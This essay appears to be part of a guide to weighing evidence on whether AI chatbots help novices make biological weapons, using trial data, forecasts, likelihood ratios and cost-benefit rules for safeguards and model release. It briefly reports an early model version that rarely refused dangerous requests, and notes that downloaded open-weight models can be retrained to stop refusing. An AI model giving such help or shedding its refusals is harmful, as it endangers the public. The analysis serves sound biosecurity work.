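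Later accounts can also misdescribe what transcripts show. An automated monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, records AI incidents from news reports. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) describes the testers' conversations as "confirming the AI's role in enabling this harm", although the conversations had harmed nobody. A researcher counting incidents in such a database could mistake a safety test for an attack.

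### Why rare attacks are hard to interpret

If AI or any earlier technology had made biological attacks easy, one might expect more of them, but the number of past attacks is uncertain. *From pandemics to preparedness* gives 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019, or about two every three years. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* counts 123 events involving non-state actors and biological agents from 1990 to 2020, or about four a year. Much of this sixfold difference in rates probably comes from what each source counts as an event.

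Few incidents cause deaths. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a review that found 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014, of which only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone. Many recorded incidents are hoaxes, threats or attacks without casualties. Records also often omit failed attempts. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* warns that its data, from the widely used Global Terrorism Database, leave out failed and undetected incidents.

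The number of successful attacks depends on how many people seriously try and what share of them succeed. A low number could therefore mean that barriers are high or that few people want to carry one out. Suppose two groups a year make a serious attempt, each with a 1% chance of success. On average, one attack would succeed every 50 years. The average would be the same with one serious attempt every 25 years and a 50% chance of success.

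If AI removed every barrier, attacks in the first world would rise from one every 50 years to two a year, a hundredfold increase. In the second, they would only double, to one every 25 years. The record of successful attacks can't show which world is closer to ours, but the difference matters more than almost anything else for judging what AI could change.

Records of failed attempts could help tell the two worlds apart, because 50 years would leave about 99 failures in the first and only one in the second. Leitenberg (2009), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, calls the history of attempts by non-state actors "remarkably limited" and lists four significant episodes, including Aum Shinrikyo's. This suggests that serious attempts are rare and that motivation explains much of the record. But many failures probably went unrecorded, so the true number of attempts could be many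 times higher.

Beliefs about how hard biological weapons are to make also affect motivation. Warnings that they were easy to make helped attract al-Qaeda's interest, and reports that chatbots can help make them might attract others, even if the chatbots' advice is poor.

### The rule of three

A record with no events still limits how likely the event can be. If something has not happened in n years, the upper 95% bound on its yearly chance is about 3/n. This is because, if the chance each year is p, the chance of n years without an event is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If the yearly chance were higher, a quiet period that long would have less than about a 5% chance of occurring.

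No terrorist group or individual is known to have killed 1,000 people with a biological weapon in the 56 years from 1970 to 2025. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the annual chance of such an attack is 3/56, or about 5.4%, which corresponds to one attack every 19 years. The true chance could be far lower, but this record can't rule out a risk that most governments would consider alarming. Lowering the bound to 1% a year would take 300 years without an attack.

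The calculation also assumes that the annual chance of a catastrophe was the same in 1975 as in 2025. If AI has changed that chance, the earlier years are evidence about a different situation. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, which leaves about four years of relevant evidence. The shortcut is inaccurate for so few years, but the exact calculation gives an upper bound of about 53% a year, which rules out very little. Preparation also takes time, so an attacker whom AI helped in 2025 might not be ready yet. The absence of an AI-assisted catastrophe so far is therefore very weak evidence that AI has had no effect.

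### Predictions of attack since the 1990s

Forecasters can take account of changes that the record doesn't yet reflect, but past warnings of biological terrorism give reason to doubt their predictions. After Aum's sarin attack in 1995 and the anthrax letters in 2001, several public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet programme, found in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (2018) that no such attack with biological weapons had happened.

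A decade without the predicted attack counts heavily against forecasters who were nearly certain it would happen. It counts much less against a forecaster who gave the attack a 30% chance, since that forecaster thought a decade without one was more likely. When ten experts are wrong about the same decade, their errors are not ten independent failures.

Many of the predictions were too vague to score. In 2005 the US senator William Frist called a biological terror attack within ten years "inevitable". Small incidents happen about once a year, so his prediction was almost certain to come true if it covered any attack, but it was wrong if he meant a catastrophe. According to a reply to Leitenberg in Issues in Science and Technology, experts in 2004 thought it all but inevitable that terrorists would "eventually" be able to launch mass-casualty attacks, a prediction that can't be refuted because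 it has no deadline. Leitenberg himself wrote in 2009 that the constant warnings might bring about such an attack "sooner rather than later".

Leitenberg blames part of the exaggeration on confusing vulnerability assessments with threat assessments. A vulnerability assessment estimates how bad an attack would be, while a threat assessment identifies who is able and willing to carry one out. A US government model from 2006 covered more than a million combinations of conditions, but its likelihoods came partly from expert opinion. Leitenberg thinks those experts probably had little intelligence about real groups, which more computing could not supply.

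Recent surveys can have similar problems. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that 70% of more than 100 national security experts believe AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The result shows how widespread the concern is. But nobody will be able to check whether the experts were right, because "meaningfully" has no number attached and the 70% combines people who see a danger now with people who expect one later.

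### Forecasts that someone can check

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, for the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The researchers asked them to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI gained various abilities.

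The median expert gave a 0.3% chance. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also strengthened their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These answers are useful for showing what experts think matters, but much less reliable as measurements of risk.

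Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. That result met the condition for the participants' 1.5% risk forecast. Yet when the institute later asked a panel about a slightly broader kind of outbreak, the median forecast was again 0.3%. Either the first group overestimated what the test result would mean, or the second gave it too little weight.

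The later panel forecast the results of Active Site's laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it.

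Forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed with AI, but their forecast for novices without AI may have been only a little high. If the true rate with AI had been the forecast 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than one in a million. If the true rate without AI had been the forecast 12%, a group of 76 would still have produced five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

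The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% without AI and 40% with it, compared with 8% and 16% for the superforecasters. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain. The gap between the virologists' two medians was ten percentage points, close to the superforecasters' eight. The virologists' larger mistake was overestimating how well beginners would do in a laboratory even without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard laboratory work was to learn.

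In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's researchers writes that registering predictions beforehand gave the team a useful reference point. Without them, anyone could have said afterwards that the result was obvious. The predictions also let Parry and colleagues see whether people changed their minds. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

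Forecasters also considered a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Under that scenario, their median risk estimate roughly doubled, to 0.7%. This is a smaller increase than the fivefold difference in laboratory success, which makes sense if laboratory skill is one of several barriers. The estimates include outbreaks caused by laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so they don't measure the chance of a biological attack alone.

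Forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the first survey about the trial, a quarter of them put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed after they saw the results and one another's answers, but people can agree on a wrong number.

The historical record isn't enough to tell which of them is right. If the yearly chance of a deliberate attack on this scale had been 0.3% since 1970, the chance of no such attack in 56 years would have been about 85%. At 1.5% a year, it would still have been about 43%.

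The expert forecasts that can be scored were wrong in both directions, so discounting all expert worry by a fixed amount would be a mistake. Experts expected AI to take years longer to pass a difficult virology test than it did, and expected novices to gain much more from AI in a laboratory than they did. Two errors don't establish a pattern, but they suggest caution about inferring what people will do with a model directly from its abilities. Parry and colleagues have collected forecasts for a repeat of the laboratory trial. The median forecaster expects 7% of novices with AI to succeed if the repeat uses 2026 models, and 11% if it takes place in 2030.

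## Weighing old and new evidence together

The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey had to revise an estimate after learning one new result. A reader who also has Soviet archives, benchmark scores and company reports to consider needs a procedure, if only to notice when a single piece of evidence has moved the whole judgement. Five steps are enough:

1. Fix the claim, including the actor, the stage, the AI system, the comparison and the outcome.
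2. List the sources, and trace each one back to the witnesses, documents or tests behind it.
3. Grade each source for directness, reliability, independence and currency.
4. Estimate how much more probable each piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.
5. Combine the estimates, counting shared evidence once.

### Grading the sources

One example is the claim that a chatbot available in December 2026, with its safeguards off, doubles a novice's odds of completing the core laboratory sequence from Active Site's trial, compared with the internet alone.

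Directness is how closely the people, task and outcome in a source match those in the claim. Reliability is how likely the source is to have its facts right. Independence is how little its information overlaps with that of the other sources on the list. Currency is whether the conditions behind its conclusion still hold. The premise-by-premise test for historical cases can be a better guide to this than the publication date.

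A recent source can still have low directness. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 149 changes that scientists had made to published methods during real experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. The benchmark covers the everyday work of adapting a method, which earlier tests mostly missed, and it uses models from 2026. But it grades models' answers, while the claim is about what novices can do in a laboratory.

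The table grades five sources against the claim. The grades are judgements, and most would change if the claim were about experts or states.

| Source | Directness | Reliability | Independence | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site's laboratory trial | High | High, but with few successes | High | Fairly low: models from mid-2025 |
| Zhang and colleagues' paper trial | Low: written answers | Middling | High | Fairly low: models from 2025 |
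| Sivakumar and colleagues' benchmark | Low: no novices | Middling | High | High |
| The Stepnogorsk case | Low: trained staff, industrial production | Middling on the delay, low on its cause | Low: overlapping witnesses | Middling |
| Parry and colleagues' forecasts for a 2026 repeat | High | Low: earlier forecasts were too high | Low: forecasters had seen the 2025 result | High |

Averaging the four grades would be a mistake. Even a perfectly reliable account of Soviet industrial production provides little evidence about what a student could do with a chatbot. A forecast that draws on Active Site's result can't confirm that result.

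### What each kind of evidence is best for

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recommends asking which stage a technology helps with, whether the effect extends beyond that stage, and what new complications it brings. These questions also help decide which evidence to use.

| Stage | What historical cases offer | What recent tests offer | Better guide in late 2026 |
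|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | How real groups chose their aims, and why they changed them | Paper trials with novices and experts | Recent tests for the quality of plans, history for motives |
| Acquisition | How secrecy and police attention got in the way | Written plans, with no real purchases | Neither is strong |
| Production | Trained staff working on an industrial scale | Laboratory trials with novices, and benchmarks | Recent tests for novices' laboratory skills, history for large programmes |
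| Weaponisation | State programmes that ran for years | Almost nothing public | History |
| Delivery | A few attacks and many failures | Experts' opinions of chatbot transcripts | History |
| Joining the stages in secret | Whole programmes, followed over years | Almost nothing | History, especially for states |

History is the better guide to the later stages mainly because the law and ordinary caution prevent anyone from running trials of them, but the historical record is still limited. Sources on the Soviet programme have the least detail on what its weapons could do, so a judgement about weaponisation should be very uncertain even though nobody disputes which evidence to use.

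### A likelihood ratio for the Active Site result

A likelihood ratio is how probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio above one supports the claim, a ratio below one counts against it, and a ratio of one gives no reason to change how likely we think the claim is.

To use the likelihood ratio, a reader first converts a starting belief into odds by dividing the chance that the claim is true by the chance that it is false. A belief of 50% gives odds of 1, and a belief of 20% gives odds of 0.25. The reader then multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds. The new probability is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds.

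The simplest calculation uses only the trial's null result. Suppose the models of mid-2025 either doubled the odds of completing the core sequence or made no difference. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* puts the trial's power to detect a doubling at about 36%, so a null result would occur about 64% of the time if AI did double the odds. If AI made no difference, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would give a null result about 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.64/0.95, or about 0.67. Someone who initially gave the doubling a 50% chance should therefore lower that to about 40%.

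A significant result would have had a ratio of 0.36/0.05, or 7.2, and would have moved the same person from 50% to 88%. The trial's low power meant from the start that it could provide much stronger evidence for a doubling than against one.

A second calculation uses the actual counts, four successes among 77 people with AI and five among 76 without it. Nobody knows the true success rate without AI, so each hypothesis gets the rate that fits the data best. If AI made no difference, the best fit is 5.9% in both groups. If AI doubled the odds, it is 4.0% without AI and 7.7% with it. The likelihood ratio compares the probability of these exact counts under the two hypotheses:

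(0.040⁵ × 0.960⁷¹ × 0.077⁴ × 0.923⁷³) / (0.059⁹ × 0.941¹⁴⁴) ≈ 0.42

A belief of 50% now falls to 30%.

The two answers differ because the first calculation treats all null results as equal evidence. Ten successes in the AI group against five in the other would also have been a null result, but would have favoured a doubling by about 2.5 to one. In the actual trial, the AI group had slightly fewer successes, which counts against a doubling more than a typical null result does. The figure of 0.42 is better because it uses more of the data. The cruder method is still useful when a publication reports only its power and the lack of a significant difference.

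The ratio depends heavily on how the unknown success rate without AI is treated. Fixing that rate at the observed 6.6% under both hypotheses would lower the ratio to about 0.12, because doubling it would mean nine or ten expected successes in the AI group. But the 6.6% is based on only five successes, and the true rate could easily be 4%. Another method takes the total of nine successes as given and considers only how they split between the groups. It also gives 0.42, which offers some support for that figure.

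The ratio also depends on the size of the effect in the claim, so "AI helps novices" has no likelihood ratio until that size is specified. By the same method, the ratio is about 0.16 for a tripling of the odds, which lowers a prior probability of 50% to 14%, and about 0.84 for a 25% increase in the odds, which lowers it only to 46%. The trial can support one version of the claim and count against another. Active Site's analysis of all five tasks together gave a probability of about 86% that AI helped at least a little, while the core-sequence counts are evidence against a doubling.

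The forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk fell by a similar amount, about a third. Parry and colleagues report that it fell from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 who had predicted the trial best. But these changes don't measure how far the forecasters lowered their estimate of AI's effect, because they had also learned that novices without AI did worse than expected. That is a reason to lower the risk estimate whether or not AI makes any difference.

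### Allowing for newer models

The trial tested models available in mid-2025, but the claim is about those available in December 2026. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, as one of its researchers points out in a post for METR.

One way to allow for this is to assume that uplift only grows, so that if the models of mid-2025 helped, today's do too. Let c be the chance that the mid-2025 models already helped, given that today's do. If today's models help, there is a probability c that the trial tested helpful models, and a probability 1 − c that it tested models that didn't help yet. In the second case, the trial's result is exactly as probable as it would be if today's models were no help either, so it has a ratio of one. The likelihood ratio (LR) for the claim about today's models is the weighted average:

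c × LR + (1 − c)

With c = 0.3 and LR = 0.42, the result is 0.3 × 0.42 + 0.7, or about 0.83, which lowers a belief of 50% only to 45%. If these numbers are right, the largest laboratory trial yet published is weak evidence about the models people use now.

Anyone who dislikes the result can pick a low c and nearly erase its effect, but c can be checked against what that person believed before seeing the trial. If uplift only grows, c equals their earlier probability that the 2025 models doubled the odds, divided by their earlier probability that today's models do. Someone who started at 50% for today's models and uses a c of 0.3 is implying that they gave the 2025 models a 15% chance. If they had in fact given those models a 40% chance, they must use a c of 0.8, and their belief about today's models should fall from 50% to about 35%. When people register their predictions before a trial,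 others can check that they use the c those predictions imply.

Evidence about how models have changed can also inform c. Rodriguez and colleagues gave readers a reason to lower it when they found that models from 2026 avoid several mistakes that misled participants. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) describes a proposal for doing this routinely. Researchers would record in detail how people used the models during a large trial, match their successes and failures to benchmark tasks, and run those tasks on every new model. The results would be "correlates of uplift", a cheap substitute for repeating the trial. This could save a lot of money, since METR's post puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million. But the substitute would work only if success on those tasks kept predicting success in the laboratory, so researchers would still need to run new trials, and the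 post suggests about two a year.

The assumption that uplift only grows is reasonable for models with their safeguards off. It is less reliable for the versions companies sell, because a stronger filter can make a newer model less helpful to an attacker than an older one. The comparison group can also improve, for instance if better laboratory videos appear online. Either change makes the old trial weaker evidence about the present, but doesn't make it evidence of danger.

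Historical cases need the same kind of discount. For example, the Stepnogorsk case might be used to support the claim that a similar team would still need in-person help today, even with AI. If the obstacles that slowed the staff there still exist, the case supports the claim as strongly as it ever did. If AI has removed them, the case provides no evidence either way, because the staff would have faced a long delay in the 1980s whether or not the claim is true today. A reader who isn't sure whether the obstacles remain should give the case a weight somewhere in between.

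The obstacles should be weighed separately because AI has reduced the problem of incomplete instructions more than the problem of adapting a method to a new site. The best model in Sivakumar and colleagues' benchmark still lost about two fifths of the marks on adaptation, and even a good written change would need testing in the laboratory. The delay should also count for less as evidence because its cause is uncertain.

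### Combining the sources

If two pieces of evidence are independent, a reader can multiply their likelihood ratios. They are independent if, once someone knows whether the claim is true, learning one result would not help predict the other.

Zhang and colleagues' paper trial, in which AI more than tripled the share of written questions that novices answered correctly, can serve as the second source. If today's models double novices' odds in the laboratory, a large effect on written answers is, say, 95% likely. If they don't, it is still perhaps 75% likely, because people can write better answers without getting better at hands-on lab work. Dividing 95% by 75% gives a ratio of about 1.27. Multiplying that by the laboratory trial's discounted ratio of 0.83 gives about 1.05, which raises a belief of 50% to 51%.

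Both percentages for the paper trial are guesses. Someone who thinks that written gains rarely occur without laboratory gains might lower the 75% to 50%, and would end at about 61%. On either view, the conclusion after these two trials still depends a good deal on the starting belief. People may agree on every published number and still disagree about novices and current models because they differ over c or their starting beliefs.

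Counting dependent sources as independent can distort a conclusion much more than a bad guess about one ratio. In the classic case, an American intelligence estimate concluded in October 2002 that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile facilities for making them. Investigators found neither after the invasion of 2003. The presidential commission that examined the failure reported in its *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) that virtually all the information on the mobile facilities came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

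The Defense Intelligence Agency had circulated almost 100 reports from him. If an analyst treated each report as independent and gave it a ratio of only 1.1, the combined ratio would be nearly 14,000. The commission observed that frequent reports on one topic give "an impression of confirming evidence", even when they all come from the same source. Three other people had each supplied one report about mobile facilities, and these proved unreliable too. One later took back his statement, and intelligence officers had already judged another to be a fabricator before the October estimate used his report.

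*The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) traces how Curveball's information reached American officials. He spoke to German officials in English and Arabic, they recorded his statements in German, and American officials translated those records into English. The Germans refused to let the Americans question him, and only one American official had met him before the invasion. Yet Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council that other sources had corroborated Curveball's account.

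Readers of the debate about AI can also count the same evidence more than once, even if nobody lies. For example, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on one benchmark. That result appears in both METR's post and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues, and it also met a condition in a forecasting survey. If a reader gives the result a likelihood ratio of two, counting it once raises a probability of 50% to 67%, while counting it three times raises it to 89%.

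Different benchmarks can overlap as well. METR notes in its post that scores on many of them appear highly correlated across subjects. If the errors in five benchmarks had a correlation of 0.9, averaging the five would reduce uncertainty about as much as averaging 1.1 independent benchmarks. Accounts of the Soviet programme have a similar problem, because several rely on a small circle of former weapons scientists.

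The remedy is to group sources by origin before giving them ratios. One set of interviews gets one ratio, however many articles quote it. A later publication adds evidence only if it includes a new check, such as a document, a sample or a second look at the raw data. Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis of Active Site's notebooks is such a check. It corrects the reading of one task, but it isn't a second trial. A reader who has used it to choose c has already counted it.

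Some people are connected to both the older research and the new trial, but this is a smaller problem than if the two shared data. Kathleen Vogel, who has written about the importance of tacit knowledge, and Jens Kuhn, who worked on the 2012 history of the Soviet programme, both sat on Active Site's advisory board. The trial's success counts don't depend on their historical research, so each body of work can still be used to check the other.

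### Other common errors

A null result does not prove safety. Lowering a probability from 50% to below 5% takes a combined likelihood ratio of about 0.05. A trial with counts like Active Site's contributes a ratio of 0.42, so it would take four such trials, all independent and all testing current models. Even then, the conclusion would cover only whether AI doubles novices' odds on those laboratory tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* warns against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

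The opposite error is to give a null result no weight. If a success for the AI group would have raised someone's belief in uplift, a null result has to lower it at least a little. The analysts who studied Iraq broke this rule. According to the commission, their reasonable suspicion hardened into a presumption, and they then demanded evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. They took signs to the contrary as further proof of how well Iraq was hiding them, so their belief no longer depended on what the evidence showed.

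**Preferring a source for its date or its conclusion.** A benchmark from August 2026 is newer than Active Site's trial but is less direct evidence for a claim about novices. A history of the Soviet programme is older than both but more useful on organisation. Preference for a conclusion is harder to notice. Rodriguez and colleagues recall that some people took the trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge matters, while others took it as a sign that the models weren't good enough yet. Both readings are possible. Readers can check for this preference by imagining the same study with the opposite result. Someone who would have praised its random assignment in that case shouldn't dismiss the actual result because the tasks were artificial.

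It is a mistake to treat evidence that AI helps with production as evidence that someone could build a finished weapon, without accounting for the other stages required. Historians can make the opposite mistake if they use the difficulty of military delivery to argue that a novice couldn't do the laboratory work.

Headline totals can mix subjects in the same way. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes a study with 527 teams of non-specialists, while Active Site's had 153 people. The teams covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, with three experimental groups. An even split would put about 44 teams in each group for biology, so the figure to weigh against other biological evidence is closer to 44 than to 527. Forty-four teams is still a substantial number. The study also tested a model before its release, so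 its results had a better chance of being current when they appeared.

### Interested parties and withheld results

Nearly everyone who produces evidence on this question has a stake in the answer. AI companies sell the models, biosecurity organisations raise money to reduce the risk, and scholars want to defend positions they have published. Excluding every source with a stake would leave almost no evidence.

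It is better to ask how likely the source would be to report the same thing if the truth were different. In an invented example, a company and an outside laboratory both announce that a model gives no dangerous help. If the model is safe, each would say so 95% of the time. If it is dangerous, the laboratory would miss the danger 20% of the time and the company 60%, because the company tests less thoroughly or reads unclear results in its own favour. The laboratory's announcement alone would lower a 50% belief in danger to 17%. The company's is weaker evidence, but alone it would still lower that belief to 39%. An announcement that hurts the company's interests would deserve more weight than usual.

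The funders of Active Site's trial included the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped with design and operations. The Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. According to the paper, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Advance registration and blind assessment make it hard for a funder to alter the count of successes, but they provide less protection against influence over which tasks and participants to study or whether to publish.

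People can have a non-financial interest in how evidence turns out. Prados writes that the CIA's weapons analysts had already used Curveball's claims in the October estimate, so they had a stake in his being truthful by the time colleagues questioned him. Anyone who has published a firm view on AI and biological weapons, in either direction, is in a similar position when the next trial appears.

Missing evidence is harder to weigh, and there is a lot of it. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that key evidence about malicious actors and what holds them back is confidential, as are some safety assessments of AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers and researchers report their results in varying detail, or withhold them because they are sensitive. Its list of gaps also includes legal limits on weapons studies, classified data on states,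 and the fact that most evaluations test one tool at a time, although a real project might combine several.

If a study doesn't exist because the law forbids it, its absence provides no evidence about the danger, since the law would forbid it whether the danger was large or small. When a gap in the evidence could hide either more risk or less, as with tests of single tools, the reader should widen the range of uncertainty without changing the central estimate.

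Withholding a result is evidence about it only if the decision to withhold depends on the result. If an institute keeps the details of every biological test secret, outsiders can learn nothing from its silence about one model. But suppose a developer publishes 80% of its reassuring results and 30% of its alarming ones. It then withholds 70% of alarming results and 20% of reassuring ones, a ratio of 3.5, so silence should raise a 50% belief that a result was alarming to 78%. Outsiders rarely know these percentages, but if a developer used to publish a particular test and stops without explanation, they have reason to wonder whether the latest result was alarming. A rule requiring developers to publish the same kind of summary after every test would remove this problem.

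Such a summary needs only the number of participants, the comparison group, the success rates and the state of the safeguards. These are enough to calculate a likelihood ratio, and none of them would help an attacker. If even those are secret, an independent reviewer with the right clearance can examine the data and publish a judgement. Prados's account shows why the reviewer needs the underlying records and not just a briefing. Several CIA officers doubted Curveball before Powell's speech, but Powell never heard about their doubts, even though he spent days checking the speech at the agency's headquarters.

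## Deciding how much evidence is enough to act on

Suppose two people have weighed the same evidence, and both think there is a 10% chance that a new model gives novices enough uplift to matter. One has to decide whether to start work on a safety filter, and the other whether to ban a whole class of models. Even though they agree about the evidence, the first should probably go ahead and the second probably shouldn't, because a ban is a much more drastic step.

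### A rule for acting

A simple rule from cost-benefit analysis is to take a measure when

p × r × L > C

The probability that AI gives material uplift, p, comes from weighing the evidence together. L is the expected harm that the uplift would add if it exists, r is the share of that harm the measure would remove, and C is the measure's cost. Acting is justified when p × r × L is at least C, so the lowest p that justifies it is C / (r × L).

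Suppose, for illustration, that L is $10 billion and r is 0.5, so the measure would prevent $5 billion of expected harm if the uplift is real. It is then justified at a cost of $100 million if p is above 2%, and at a cost of $2 billion if p is above 40%. Someone who puts p at 10% should accept the measure at $100 million and reject it at $2 billion.

L is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a trial in which AI helped many more novices succeed, and the forecasters' median estimate of the yearly risk of a major outbreak rose by about 0.4 percentage points. If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, that would be 400 extra expected deaths a year, or $4 billion at $10 million a life. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* gives a personal estimate of around 100,000 expected deaths a year if developers published the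 weights of models that significantly help amateurs, which is $1 trillion at the same value per life.

The $2 billion measure would need a p of 100% with the first figure, but only 0.4% with the second. The estimates describe different situations, since the second assumes that anyone can download the models. Still, the gap between them shows that people who seem to disagree about the evidence may instead disagree about L.

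The rule also treats uplift as either present or absent, when its size matters too. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a small uplift that adds $1 billion of harm, and a 2% chance of a large one that adds $50 billion. The small uplift contributes $200 million to the expected harm and the large one contributes $1 billion, so most of the case for acting comes from the less likely possibility. A fuller calculation would add up the expected harm from every possible size of uplift.

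The threshold for acting also depends on who decides. A company pays most of the cost of its own safeguards, but most of the harm from an attack would fall on the public. If the company counts only a tenth of that harm, it will wait until p reaches 20% before adopting a safeguard that society would want at 2%.

Measures also overlap. A second measure that halves the harm can act only on the half that the first one left, so at the same cost, p must be 4% to justify it. Finally, the rule doesn't account for what people might learn by waiting, or for whether they can undo a decision.

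### Five decisions

In the five decisions below, L is again $10 billion, an invented figure, but it now applies to each year that people can use a model that gives material uplift.

**Preparing safeguards.** A filter removes no harm until someone switches it on, but a developer that starts building one only after uplift appears will be late. If the work takes six months and the filter would remove half of the harm, starting early avoids $2.5 billion of expected harm. If the work costs $20 million, it is worth doing once p is above 0.8%, so a reasonable suspicion is enough to justify it. OpenAI has planned on this basis. Before any of its models had reached a "High" level of biological ability, it wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its coming models to do so.

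**Switching safeguards on.** The main costs are lost sales and blocked research, but the developer can adjust the safeguards later. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. If the cost falls in proportion to the number of blocks, the same cut would reduce a $100 million cost to $15 million, and the p needed from 2% to 0.3%. A more precise filter therefore needs less evidence to justify it, but only if it still stops as much dangerous work as the old one did.

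**Delaying a release.** A delay prevents harm directly only while it lasts. One month of uplift would do about $830 million of harm, so if a month's delay costs the developer $500 million, avoiding that harm justifies it only when p is above 60%. The better reason for a short delay is usually that testers might find a problem. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of the OpenAI model in the three weeks before its release. An early version, with its outer filters off, rarely refused one kind of dangerous request that previous models had always refused. OpenAI then supplied a corrected version. The outer filters, when on, blocked these requests throughout, so the correction restored a second layer of protection.

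Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the downloaded copies or add a filter to every one. Users can also retrain the model to stop it refusing requests. The decision to publish therefore has to be based on what the model can do without its safeguards.

**Passing a law.** A law binds even developers whose models pose no danger, and legislators may take years to correct a mistake. It may also cover only part of the problem. If half of the dangerous use would move to foreign models, r falls by half and the required p doubles. But a law requiring developers to publish the sample sizes and success rates of their tests needs far less justification than a ban, because it would cost little and produce better evidence.

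### Why irreversible choices need stronger evidence of safety

Suppose two developers have identical models. Releasing either model would bring $600 million in benefits, but would also do $10 billion of harm a year if the model gives material uplift.

The first developer keeps the weights on its own computers. Six months later a trial finds the uplift, and the developer tightens its safeguards. The mistake costs $5 billion, so the release is a reasonable gamble if p is below 12%. The second developer publishes the weights. The harm continues until the model adds nothing to what people can get elsewhere, say for three years, and the mistake costs $30 billion. This release is reasonable only if p is below 2%.

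These figures overstate the advantage of the closed release, because they assume that the trial finds the uplift and that the new safeguards remove all of it. They may also understate the benefits of openness. Researchers can inspect an open model and test it freely, and *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* suggests that open models could reduce larger risks from AI by speeding up safety research. If openness tripled the benefits, the limit for the second developer would rise to 6%, still half the limit for the first.

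Withholding a model's weights, unlike releasing them, is easy to reverse, because the developer can publish them later, when it knows more. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a tiered approach, in which a developer opens a model further as it demonstrates that doing so is safe, and restricts access where there are credible threats. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the developer, although each tier would still need a standard for what counts as demonstrating safety.

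OpenAI offered one answer in 2025. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss model, it tested how dangerous it could make the model through further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that even then the model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High level for biology. The paper also found that the model might add slightly to the biological abilities of existing open models, without advancing them substantially. The test is a good one because it imitates what a capable attacker could do after downloading the weights, but it can't show what better training methods or tools might get out of the same weights in two years.

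### How developers decide

Developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, and they don't publish values for p or L. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the policies METR studied commit developers to protect a model's weights better and strengthen its safeguards as the model approaches a threshold.

In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. On July 17 of that year, OpenAI also took a precautionary approach, treating ChatGPT agent as having High biological and chemical capability and activating the matching safeguards, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*.

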